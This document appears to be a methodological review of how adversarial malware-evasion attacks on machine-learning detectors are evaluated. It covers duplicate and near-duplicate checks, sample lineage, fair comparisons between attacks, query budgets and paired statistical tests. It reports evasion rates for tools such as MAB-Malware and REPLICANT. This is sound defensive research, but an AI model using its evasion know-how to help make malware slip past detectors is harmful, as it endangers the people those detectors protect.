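Identical files always have the same cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, and different files practically never do. Exact duplicates can therefore be found by hashing every file in the attack's training, validation and test sets, the detector's training data and the benign material, then looking for hashes that occur in more than one set. Comparing the lists takes seconds, even with millions of files.

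If the same file hash appears in both the training and test sets, the sets share that file. Comparing hashes misses near-duplicates, though, because changing a single byte produces a completely different hash.

Hashing the attack's output as well can expose faulty tools. Košťál and Jureček had to reject repeated outputs from Pesidious and found that it sometimes returned a file unmodified, 59 times in the family part of their collection and 443 times in the type part. In a hardening experiment, the unmodified files would be original malware mislabeled as variants.

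### Near-duplicates

Researchers use similarity digests to find files that are almost the same. According to a presentation at the digital forensics conference DFRWS (2015), a small change to a file makes only a small change to its similarity digest.

TLSH, a digest from the security company Trend Micro, slides a five-byte window along the file and sorts the byte patterns into buckets. It records only the quartile of each bucket's count. Editing a few bytes changes a few counts slightly, so most buckets stay in the same quartile. *FirmwareDroid* (2021) describes the digest as a three-byte header followed by a body that holds the bucket counts. The distance between two digests is 0 for a match and grows as the files differ more.

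Another digest, ssdeep, cuts the file into pieces at points that depend on its content and reduces each piece to a character, so an insertion near the start changes only one or two characters. Its scores run the other way, from 0 for no detectable similarity to 100 for identical content, as *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) explains. An import hash is cruder. It hashes the list of functions that a Windows program imports, so two programs either match or don't, and reordering the list breaks the match.

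For TLSH and ssdeep, someone has to decide how similar is too similar. The security vendor Magonia reprints the error rates that Oliver, Cheng and Chen (2013), in *TLSH*, measured at different distances:

| Count as a match if the distance is | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.002% | 32.2% |
| Under 50 | 0.52% | 65.3% |
| Under 100 | 6.43% | 94.5% |

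Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, chose a distance of 30 or less when they removed near-duplicates from EMBER's successor, citing a false positive rate of 0.00181%. This sounds negligible, but it applies to each pair of files. If a researcher compares a test file with 100,000 unrelated training files, the expected number of false matches is 1.8. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

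$$1-(1-0.0000181)^{100{,}000} \approx 84\%$$

In practice, false matches probably cluster on a few kinds of file, so fewer test files would be affected. Even so, the researcher could discard many clean files while missing two thirds of the related pairs.

Researchers need to test a similarity threshold on their own data, using pairs known to be related and pairs known to be unrelated. It also helps to report the evasion rate after removing matches at several thresholds. If the rate is 40% at every threshold, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the result. If the rate falls as the threshold loosens, the removed files may have leaked or may have been easier to make evasive, and a sample of the matched pairs has to be inspected to find out which.

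A dataset described as free of near-duplicates may still have them across the training and test sets. When building EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues compared each file only with files already chosen from the same week. The training set covers 52 weeks and the test set the following 12, so this step never compared a training file with a test file. Anyone can now make that comparison because the digests are public, but 606,000 test files and 2,626,000 training files form about 1.6 trillion pairs. *Trie Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset malware forensics* (2025) explains that the search scales poorly because many standard shortcuts rely on the triangle inequality, which TLSH distances violate. Two files can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. *FirmwareDroid* reduces the work by first looking up digests that share some characters.

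### What packing does to the comparison

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small piece of code that restores it when it runs. If someone packs two almost identical programs with different keys, most of their bytes will differ, and the digests may not show that the programs are related. Strong encryption hides similarity better than simple compression, which can leave some of it visible.

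Packing can also make unrelated programs match. Two programs packed with the same tool share its unpacking code and often have a similar layout. Their visible import lists may contain only the few functions that the unpacking code needs, so their import hashes can be identical.

Researchers can unpack the files before comparing them, or at least report packed and unpacked files separately. Even for ordinary files, the evidence for similarity digests is mixed. *Beyond Precision and Recall* (Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti, 2018) concludes from earlier work that the digests find similarities quite consistently for certain malware but are unsatisfactory in many other cases. A digest match is a reason to examine two files but doesn't prove that one derives from the other.

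### Identical features

Researchers can find different files with the same features by hashing each file's feature list and comparing the hashes, which takes as little computation as the first check. They should hash the features that the attack receives, which may differ from the detector's.

Exact comparison doesn't work for the numerical summaries that a neural network produces. Liu and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, because their graph network could give slightly different summaries of the same app on different runs. A value of 1 means two summaries point in exactly the same direction, and their thresholds were all very close to 1, for example 0.9998. A researcher without a second detector to calibrate against could process some files several times and set the threshold just below the similarity between repeated runs.

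### Families and dates

A malware family is a group of programs that analysts consider related, usually because they share code or authors. Comparing family labels finds related files that comparing digests misses, such as two generations of the same malware with little code in common. But two files with the same label may not be similar, and labels derived from antivirus verdicts can be wrong or missing.

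*PhantomCall* (2026) checks whether the malware it attacked came from families in the detector's training data. The check concerns the detector's training data because the attack searches for modifications to each Windows program separately. The researchers trained one of their three detectors, SAFE+GNN, on 8,000 malicious programs from 2024 and 8,000 harmless ones. They then attacked 1,000 malware files from 2025 for each of two detection thresholds. If most of those files had belonged to families that the detector had never trained on, it might have performed poorly for that reason alone. The file counts in the last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

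| | Threshold with 0.1% false positives | Threshold with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Test files with a family label | 857 | 855 |
| Families among them | 66 | 65 |
| Families also in the training data | 49 (74.2%) | 47 (72.3%) |
| Test files from those families | 832 (97.1%) | 812 (95.0%) |
| Test files from other families | 25 | 43 |

The percentages for families and files differ because the family percentage counts each family once, regardless of how many files it has. At the stricter threshold, the 49 familiar families average 17 test files each, while the 17 new families average about 1.5. Such uneven sizes are normal, and in EMBER2024, 12 of 6,787 families account for 34% of the malware.

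The file percentage matters more here than the family percentage, which shows how varied the new malware is, because it shows how much new families could have affected the evasion rate. The best version of the attack got 974 of the 1,000 files past the detector at the stricter threshold. Even if those 974 included all 25 files from new families and all 143 unlabelled files, the attack must have succeeded on at least 806 of the 832 files from familiar families, or 97%. At the other threshold, where the reported evasion rate was 85%, the same calculation gives at least 82% for familiar families. New families therefore don't explain the high evasion rates.

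Because 143 of the 1,000 files have no family label, the share from familiar families could be anywhere from 83% to 98%. The 25 files known to come from new families are too few to measure how well the attack works on such families. If its true success rate on them were 90%, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 points.

PhantomCall's training and attack sets also share no SHA-256 hashes, which rules out exact copies. Neither that check nor the family check can show how many test files are near-duplicates of training files, since two files from one family may be almost identical or very different.

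*PhantomCall* could not check hashes or families for the other two detectors, MalConv and MalGraph. It used trained models from *MalGuise*, an earlier attack study whose researchers did not disclose the training data despite repeated requests. *PhantomCall* points out instead that both models correctly classify all the test files before modification, but this had to be true because the test set included only files that the models detected. It also reports that evasion stays high among files that the models classify as malware with at least 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on borderline files, but it doesn't show whether the models were trained on the test files.

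Dates help a little in detecting overlap. *MalGuise* appeared in 2024, so its models can't have trained on malware created in 2025. However, 2025 is when someone submitted the test files to the repository MalwareBazaar. A first-submission date gives only the latest time a file can have been created, so some of the files could be older. Without dates, researchers may have to split their data at random. Košťál and Jureček did this in an experiment on retraining detectors, and warn that it may have inflated their detection scores.

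### Lineage

The most laborious check is to trace every variant to its seed sample. Hashes can't do this because any modification changes the hash, and similarity digests are unreliable too. In Košťál and Jureček's type-sorted collection, one tool increased file size by more than 1,000% on average, so a typical seed would be a small part of its variant. *BCD* (2021) notes that ssdeep can compare two files only if it has cut them into pieces on the same scale, which is unlikely after such growth.

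The reliable method is to record each variant's lineage when generating it. Each variant gets the hash of its original seed and keeps it through any further modifications. Researchers then assign each whole lineage to either the training set or the test set.

A lineage includes the original file as well as its variants. Košťál and Jureček's dataset has at most one variant per original, so two variants of the same file can't end up on opposite sides of a split. But when they used the dataset to retrain detectors, they split the variants separately from the unmodified files, and they don't describe matching the two splits. A detector may therefore have trained on the original of a variant in the test set, which could have made that variant easier to detect. Assigning each original and its variant to the same side of the split would have prevented this overlap.

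Researchers can combine the relations found by all four checks by linking all related files and keeping each connected group on one side of the split. For example, if seed A has the same features as seed B, both lineages should go on the same side. But a single loose criterion, such as a generous similarity threshold, may link A to B, B to C, and so on, until most of the collection forms one group that can't be split. Linking files by family label has the same effect, so it makes sense to group by family only when the claim is that an attack works on new families.

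### Tests without sample lists

When the lists are missing, a researcher who can still run the attack can compare its evasion rate on files it trained on with its rate on fresh files from the same source and period. If the training files are also unknown, the researcher can use the reported test files instead.

Suppose the detector catches 400 files of each kind before modification. The attack then evades it with 240 of the seen files (60%) and 180 of the fresh ones (45%). The gap is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of

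$$15 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400}+\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{400}} \approx 15 \pm 7 \text{ points}$$

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the seen files may have been easier. Random choice evades detection with 120 of them (30%) and 104 of the fresh ones (26%), so easier files probably account for about 4 points of the gap, leaving 11. Subtracting this second uncertain difference widens the margin of error to about 9 points if the two gaps are treated as independent, giving an interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. The result suggests memorisation, but the estimate of its size is very imprecise. With 400 files in each group, the test could easily have missed a true difference of five points.

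Testing a detector on new files from another collection is harsher, but the results are harder to interpret. Košťál and Jureček trained one detector on their family-sorted malware and another on their type-sorted malware. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The family detector scored 0.996 on its own test files but 0.432 on the other collection, where it caught only 27.5% of the malware. The type detector fell only from 0.987 to 0.932. Košťál and Jureček attribute the family detector's drop to the family-sorted collection having few families and many similar samples. The drop shows that the detector's high score on held-out files didn't carry over to other malware, but it doesn't prove that any file was in both the training and test sets.

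A test that takes more computation is to split the files again and retrain the attack. Comparing a random split with one that keeps whole lineages together, using the same set sizes, shows how much the result depends on having related files in both sets. Repeating both splits several times shows how much the result varies by chance. Liu and colleagues warn that redividing the data is often not an option in security, because it can put newer files in the training set than in the test set. Splitting within each month avoids most of this problem.

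For an online learner, the equivalent is to shuffle the files and start each run with a fresh copy of the learner. Suppose the published order gives an evasion rate of 72% and ten random orders give between 58% and 63%. If the published order had also been random, it would have had a one in eleven (9%) chance of ranking highest. With 19 shuffles, that chance falls to 5%. Even an unusually favourable order may not be due to leakage, since sorting files by date or family may help the attack learn.

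Researchers can measure how much an attack gains from learning during the test by running a frozen copy and an unfrozen copy on the same files. To freeze the attack, they save its trained model, success counts and stored material, turn off further learning, and restore the saved state before each test file. If an attack described as a fixed policy does much better unfrozen, it was still learning from the test files. The frozen copy may still have memorised files before the test, so it also needs to be tested on files the attack has not seen.

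### Auditing a paper from outside

A reader with only the paper can start by comparing the sizes of the training and test sets with the size of the whole collection. If a collection has 10,000 distinct files, and researchers train an attack on 8,000 of them and test it on 3,000, at least 1,000 files must be in both sets. The paper may also give the source and dates of each set, what the researchers removed as duplicates, and whether they split the files before or after generating variants.

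Published results sometimes allow a rough behavioural test. PhantomCall tested eight ranges for a setting that controls how much the attack adds to each file. Against SAFE+GNN, the evasion rate on 209 files rose from 3.8% to 84.2% across these ranges, and the main results use the range that gave 84.2%. The main test used 1,000 files and had an evasion rate of 85.0%. If the 209 files were among them, and the attack performed the same way in both runs, it succeeded on 176 of the 209 (84.2%) and 674 of the other 791 (85.2%). The rate would then be one point lower on the files that could have influenced the choice of setting, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so there is no sign that choosing it on test files inflated the result.

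Reading the code can settle questions that the paper leaves open. The most useful parts are those that load and split the files, save the best model, and reset the attack between files. For example, a script may load the same folder for both training and testing, or save whichever model scores best on the test set. The reader also needs to confirm that this version of the code produced the published results, since researchers often tidy up or extend their code before release.

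| Finding | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The same hash in the training and test lists of the published run | Proof of overlap |
| Recorded variants of one seed in both sets | Proof of lineage overlap |
| Code that trains on the test folder | Proof, if this code produced the results |
| A close similarity digest | Warning sign; someone has to inspect the two files |
| The same source, period or malware families | Weak warning sign, and often intended |
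| A higher evasion rate on seen files | Warning sign; the files may have been easier |
| No description of the split | No evidence either way |

Even proof of overlap doesn't show that the evasion rate is too high. To test that, researchers have to remove the shared files and recalculate the rate.

### Publishing hashes without the files

Researchers often can't distribute the programs they used, but most of these checks don't require them. Although Joyce and colleagues could not release EMBER2024's files, they published each file's SHA-256 hash, TLSH digest, first-submission date, features and, where available, family label. They also published code that anyone with VirusTotal access can use to download the files. Readers can use the published data to check for exact copies, near-duplicates, identical features and shared families without handling any malware.

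An evasion study would also have to list what it used each file for: training the detector, training the attack, choosing settings, supplying benign material or testing. The list should include the hash of each variant's seed and, for an online learner, keep the order of the files. *PhantomCall* promises to release its code and dataset hashes "soon", which would let readers repeat its check for exact copies and look for files that its dataset shares with other public datasets.

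Some organisations can't publish even the hashes, because anyone who has a file can compute its hash and look it up in the list. A security company might therefore reveal which files it has obtained from customers. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) describes a private way to compare similarity digests with an adjustable threshold, designed for blocklists of unwanted files. A detector's developer and researchers testing an attack on it could use a similar system to count how many test files resemble its training data, without exchanging their lists. Readers would still have to trust that both sides had entered their complete lists.

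## What does a fair comparison between attack methods require?

A fair comparison between two attacks requires more than keeping training and test files apart. One attack may still face a weaker detector, get more queries or choose from better modifications, and any of these can raise its evasion rate. The comparison has to meet eight conditions, each preventing a different error.

| Condition | Error it prevents |
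|---|---|
| Disjoint training, validation and test sets | Rewarding the method that memorises most |
| The same detector at the same threshold | Crediting an attack for a weak detector |
| The same originally detected test files | Comparing results on easy files with results on hard ones |
| Equal information from the detector | Mistaking better feedback for a better method |
| The same action set | Mistaking better modifications for better choices |
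| Equal query budgets, including training | Mistaking extra attempts for skill |
| A check that modified files still work | Counting broken programs as successes |
| Repeated runs | Mistaking a lucky run for a better method |

The checks for copies, near-duplicates and lineage cover the first condition. The other seven concern how researchers run the test.

### The same detector and threshold

An attack can beat a rival on one detector and lose to it on another. In Song and colleagues' tests against the MalConv and EMBER detectors, Anderson and colleagues' Gym-Malware came last, behind a genetic algorithm called GAMMA. When Louthánová and colleagues ran five attacks against commercial antivirus products, Gym-Malware came first with an average evasion rate of 44.11%, ahead of two versions of GAMMA. The studies also used different files and settings, so the choice of detector may not explain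 the whole reversal. Either way, comparing one rate from each study cannot show which attack is better.

Researchers who train their own detector can save one copy, fix its threshold and test every attack against it. Antivirus products are harder to keep constant because vendors update them. Song and colleagues sent all network traffic from their test machines to a simulated network, which should also have stopped the products from updating during the tests.

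### The same originally detected files

Researchers who test against one detector can discard the files it misses and run every attack on the rest, but if they use several detectors, each one catches a different set of files.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), Li, Akil and Bertino compared nine versions of a Windows detector designed for monthly retraining on recent malware. One version had no protection against evasion, and the other eight had been hardened in different ways. The researchers set each version's threshold separately to give the same false positive rate, so the versions caught different sets of files. They therefore attacked only the files that all nine versions caught, which they call the common malware set.

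Using a common set gives all nine evasion rates the same denominator, but it excludes many files. Of the collection's 1,337 malware files from September 2024, the common set included only 54 at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 188 at 1% and 317 at 2%. The largest common set for any month had 541 files. If an attack succeeds on 13% of the files, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points with 54 files and 3 points with 541.

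One weak detector can shrink the set of files available for comparing the others. On average, the undefended version caught 70.3% of unmodified malware, while one hardened version caught only 31.3%. Reporting that hardened version separately would have left more files for comparing the other eight.

The common set is also biased, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because it contains the malware that the detectors catch most confidently. Suppose a detector catches 100 files, 50 that score well above its threshold and 50 that score just above it. Attack A succeeds on 10% of the high-scoring files and 60% of the borderline files, while attack B succeeds on 20% and 30%. Over all 100 files, A leads by 35% to 25%. If another detector in the comparison misses the borderline files, only the high-scoring files remain in the common set, and B leads by 20% to 10%.

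This bias may have contributed to one of Li and colleagues' own results. MalGuise, an attack that searches each file separately, got only 13% of the common set past the undefended version on average. They attribute this to the detector's design, which turns each file into an image and tends to smooth out small local changes. The attack software was working, since it succeeded on over 90% of common-set files against MalConv. But files that an image-based detector catches confidently may be borderline for MalConv, so this check doesn't rule out the bias. They could have measured the bias by attacking all the files that the undefended version caught.

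A comparison of attacks, unlike a comparison of detectors, usually doesn't need to be limited to files that every detector caught. Researchers can run every attack on all the files that one detector caught, compare the results, and repeat this for each detector. McFadden and colleagues attacked only the files that all seven of their detector types caught, so that differences in evasion rate would not depend on which malware each detector caught. Reporting evasion rates both for those shared files and for all the files each detector caught would show how much the restriction matters.

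A time limit can also cause methods to be scored on different files. Song and colleagues note that an antivirus scan can take seconds or minutes, so a slow attack may not finish. Suppose two attacks each have one day for the same 1,000 files. Attack A finishes all of them and succeeds on 400, or 40%. Attack B finishes 600 and succeeds on 300, which is 50% of the files it finished but only 30% of the total. The 30% is the right rate for an attacker with one day. The 50% estimates what B would achieve without a deadline, provided the unfinished files are like the finished ones. They probably aren't if B worked on many files at once and the hardest ones were still running at the end.

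A study that sets a time limit has to report how many files each method finished. McFadden and colleagues instead limited every attack to twenty queries per file. This included their version of MEME, an earlier reinforcement-learning attack.

### Equal information

Some attacks use the detector's score, while others need only its verdict. After a failed modification, a score still shows whether the file moved closer to the threshold. A comparison between the two kinds of attack therefore partly measures the value of seeing the score.

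McFadden and colleagues let every attack use a surrogate's scores, but the target returned only verdicts. This suits their own attack, REPLICANT, which learns from verdicts alone. Three of the other attacks normally have more information about the target, since APG has full access to it and AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid use its scores.

McFadden and colleagues argue that these rivals suffered because a surrogate's scores become a poor guide as the surrogate and target grow less alike. Their averages don't clearly support this, because REPLICANT lost at least as much as its rivals when the surrogate was a worse match. Although REPLICANT remained well ahead, its evasion rate fell by 17.8 points between tests with matching surrogates and tests with all combinations, compared with 12.5 for APG, 13.1 for EvadeDroid and no change for AdvDroidZero.

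The comparison therefore shows which attack did best when the target returned only verdicts. The ranking might differ for an attacker who can obtain scores, and testing this would require a second comparison in which every method receives them. Song and colleagues likewise chose the version of GAMMA that uses only verdicts. They report that access to scores left evasion rates about the same and sometimes lowered them.

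### The same action set

If two attack methods differ in both their action set and their rule for choosing actions, we can't tell from their evasion rates whether the action set or the rule made the difference.

Song and colleagues first compared whole attack frameworks. GAMMA's evasion rates were 63.6% against MalConv and 50.0% against EMBER, while their own framework, MAB-Malware, reached 97.72% and 74.4%. But GAMMA can only add benign content, Gym-Malware can also change headers and pack files, and MAB-Malware uses its own rewritten tools. Song and colleagues recognised that MAB-Malware's lead could have come from the action set, the algorithm or both.

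They then kept MAB-Malware's action set and changed only the selection rule. MAB-Malware's own rule did much better than random choice, while a tree search that they adapted from work on disguising who wrote a program was barely better than random. Against antivirus products, they compared MAB-Malware's rule only with random choice. It improved the evasion rate by 8% to 9% on two products. On the third, the two methods ended almost level, although MAB-Malware progressed faster at first.

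These tests are much better evidence that learning helped than the comparison of frameworks is. They still don't isolate the effect of MAB-Malware's choice of modifications, because it also reuses content that worked on earlier files. Comparing it with a random chooser that can also reuse successful content would separate the two effects.

McFadden and colleagues applied the same principle to a larger group of attacks. They gave REPLICANT's action set to every competing attack except AdvDroidZero and averaged the results over all combinations of surrogate and target.

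| Attack | Evasion rate | Difference from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | +19.4 points |
| MEME | 73.2% | +13.8 points |
| MAB-Malware | 71.2% | +11.8 points |
| APG | 65.2% | +5.8 points |
| AdvDroidZero (smaller action set) | 61.5% | +2.1 points |
| PSP-Mal | 59.7% | +0.3 points |
| MERLIN | 59.5% | +0.1 points |
| Random choice | 59.4% | 0 |
| EvadeDroid | 56.6% | −2.8 points |
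| AIMED-RL | 56.6% | −2.8 points |

Random choice reached three quarters of REPLICANT's evasion rate, so most of the success was available without any learning.

The gaps between REPLICANT and the other learned attacks are harder to interpret than its lead over random choice, because the attacks had unequal amounts of training. REPLICANT trained for 25,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 for MERLIN, PSP-Mal and AIMED-RL. MEME trained for 6,144 steps, the number in its original paper. Each REPLICANT episode takes at least two steps, so REPLICANT trained for at least eight times as many steps as MEME. McFadden and colleagues also removed the stage in which MEME builds its own surrogate, and they trained MEME's agent on the shared surrogate instead.

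All five competing reinforcement-learning methods came from research on Windows malware. MERLIN's result is especially surprising because one of its agents had beaten random choice by 42 points against EMBER. The method may transfer poorly to Android, or 1,000 episodes may have been too few for a much larger action set. Plotting each attack's evasion rate against the amount of training would help distinguish these explanations.

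McFadden and colleagues tested both methods with both action sets, using matching surrogates and the same features. AdvDroidZero was the exception, doing worse with the full action set.

| Attack | 662 modifications | Full set of 3,143 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| REPLICANT | 76.6% | 95.5% |

REPLICANT leads by 24.8 points with the smaller action set and 60.8 points with the full one. If each method uses the set that suits it best, the lead is 43.7 points. An attacker choosing between two complete tools would want the third comparison. A researcher studying selection rules needs the first two, which show that a shared action set can still favour one method. REPLICANT leads in all three comparisons, but the choice of action set changes the size of its lead.

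Many security researchers don't separate the contribution of the actions from that of the learned policy. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security. Fifteen (22.7%) did not clearly show that the trained agent improved on what its environment made possible without training. Six of these acknowledged the problem but did not try to separate the sources of improvement. Another 18 papers (27.3%) showed the agent's improvement only in part. Five of the survey's authors also worked on REPLICANT.

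Fewer than a quarter of the 66 papers concern adversarial samples, and the rest cover tasks such as intrusion detection and network defence, so the percentages are not estimates for malware evasion. The judgement on this item is also somewhat subjective, as the two reviewers initially agreed on 74.2% of the papers.

In their survey, McFadden and colleagues recommend testing random actions and giving competing methods the same information and capabilities. They illustrated the first recommendation with AutoRobust, in which an agent edits a sandbox report of a malicious program's behavior. They compared random edits with two kinds of trained agent, one with access to the detector's internal state and one without, and ran each 20 times with 20 evaluation episodes per run. The trained agents could do better, but random edits were already effective, and access to the detector's internal state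 did not guarantee an improvement. They conclude that much of the performance comes from the available edits. The agents edited reports, not programs, so the experiment doesn't show that working malware would evade the detector equally well.

### Counting every query

The ranking of two attacks can change with the query budget. After twenty queries, REPLICANT's policy was far ahead of the unchanged variants that had evaded a surrogate, but on average it needed up to three queries to overtake them. A test with one query per file could well have reversed the ranking. Reporting the evasion rate after each query avoids choosing a single budget.

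An attack method can seem better only because it gets more attempts at each file. Louthánová and colleagues raised Gym-Malware's average evasion rate from 44.11% to 58.35% by combining the attack with itself. The algorithm was the same, but it apparently got a second attempt at each file.

Average query counts can mislead too. REPLICANT averaged 7.4 queries per file, and random choice averaged 10.4. If every failed file used all twenty queries, a successful file took about four with either method, and REPLICANT's average was lower because it failed on fewer files, not because it succeeded sooner.

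For a learned policy, researchers also have to count the queries made during training. Suppose a policy needs 100,000 training queries and then 5 per file, while a per-sample search needs no training and 60 queries per file. For $n$ new files, the policy is cheaper when

$$100{,}000 + 5n < 60n$$

so $n$ has to be greater than $100{,}000/55$, or about 1,818 files.

| New files | Learned policy, total queries | Per-sample search, total queries |
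|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,500 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 105,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,819 | 109,095 | 109,140 |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |

This calculation assumes that both methods succeed equally often. If the policy succeeds on 50% of files and the search on 70%, the fairer measure is the number of queries per evasive file. The policy then needs fewer queries per evasive file only beyond about 2,640 files.

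REPLICANT trains against a surrogate, so its training uses none of the target's query budget, but it still requires data, computing time and a surrogate that resembles the target. A study can report surrogate queries separately, because an attacker can make them without the target's operator noticing.

After MAB-Malware gets a file past the detector, it removes the modifications one at a time and queries the detector again to find out which were necessary. These queries are easy to overlook, and in the published pseudocode they don't reduce the number of attempts left. They belong in the total because, although they come too late to help with the current file, the attack applies what it learns from them to later files. It is also easy to overlook the extra attempts given to files that go back into the queue because their variants no longer work.

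### Working files and repeated runs

Counting broken files as successful evasions can reverse the ranking of two attacks if one breaks more programs than the other. Suppose attack A gets 50% of files past the detector but only 40% of its evasive variants still work, while attack B gets 35% past and 96% of them work. If only working files count, the evasion rate is 20% for A and about 34% for B.

Both attacks also need the same opportunity to replace broken variants. An attack that can check a file, discard it and try again has an advantage over one whose files researchers check only at the end.

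McFadden and colleagues evaluated REPLICANT on lists of features, using the known effect of each modification, instead of running every modified app. They chose modifications that should preserve an app's behaviour, and their evasion rates depend on that assumption. The comparison between attacks is probably more reliable than the rates, because nearly all the attacks used the same modifications. An attack that applies more of them to each app could still break more apps.

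Repeated runs show how much a result depends on chance during training. In the survey of 66 papers, 38 (57.6%) neither discussed multiple training runs nor analysed how results varied. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

In the REPLICANT study, AIMED-RL averaged 72.0% against a linear detector over ten random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of ±9.4 points. This implies that single runs typically differed from the average by 13 to 15 points. PSP-Mal averaged 77.3% against the same detector, so a study with one run of each could easily have put AIMED-RL ahead. Each seed also changed the data split and the test files, so not all of the variation came from training.

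Running an attack ten times on the same 500 files gives a good estimate of how it does on those files, but the sample size still limits what the results show about other malware.

### A paired test on shared files

Suppose two attacks work on the same 500 files, all of which the detector originally caught.

| | B evades | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A evades | 165 | 60 |
| A fails | 35 | 240 |

A succeeds on 225 files (45%) and B on 200 (40%). Only the 95 files on which their results differ help to decide which is better. If the attacks were equally good, each of those files would be as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

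$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-35)^2}{60+35} = \frac{625}{95} \approx 6.58$$

The lead is 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time ($p \approx 0.01$). Treating the two results as if they came from separate groups of 500 files would widen the margin to about 6.1 points, too wide to rule out a tie.

The test assumes that the files are independent, and near-duplicates violate this assumption. Suppose the 500 files are really 100 groups of five almost identical programs, and each attack either succeeds on all five or fails on all five. The 60 files that favour A are then only 12 groups, and the 35 that favour B are 7. The test statistic becomes

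$$\frac{(12-7)^2}{12+7} \approx 1.32$$

and $p$ rises to about 0.25. An exact version of the test, better suited to such small counts, gives 0.36. The lead is still 5 points, but the evidence for it is much weaker because the original calculation counted every result five times.

Real near-duplicates don't always behave identically, so the true $p$-value may lie between these extremes. An evaluator can keep one file from each group, but this discards information if the group's members behave differently. Another option is to swap the labels A and B at random for whole groups, repeat this thousands of times and count how often the gap is at least 25 files. If it is in 8% of the repetitions, $p$ is about 0.08.

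Even a sound paired test compares only the trained copies that attacked the files. If the methods involve training, researchers need to train several copies of each independently to show that one method's lead doesn't depend on a single lucky training run.

### A protocol for reporting results

A fair comparison requires researchers to fix the detector, threshold, action set, feedback and query budget before the test. They choose all settings on validation files, set aside a separate test set and keep related files in the same split. They then remove the files that the detector already misses and run random action selection alongside the other methods. They count broken and unfinished files as failures.

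Per-sample searches, online learners and frozen policies need separate results, because they use earlier files differently.

| | How to run it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample search | Clear everything it has stored before each file | Evasion rate at several query budgets |
| Online learner | Start a fresh copy for each of several random file orders | Evasion rate as the number of processed files grows; then the rate of a frozen copy on held-out files |
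| Frozen policy | Restore the same saved state before each held-out file; test several independently trained copies | Evasion rate, training queries and queries per test file |

Publishing the outcome for each file, with its hash and group, lets other researchers repeat the paired test or add another attack later.

To rank searches, frozen policies and online learners together, researchers need to state the number of new files. For 100, 1,000 and 10,000 files, for example, they can report how many working evasive files each method produces and how many queries it needs in total. A search may need the fewest queries for 100 files, and a frozen policy the fewest for 10,000. An online learner's rate for each number of files needs to come from a run of that length.
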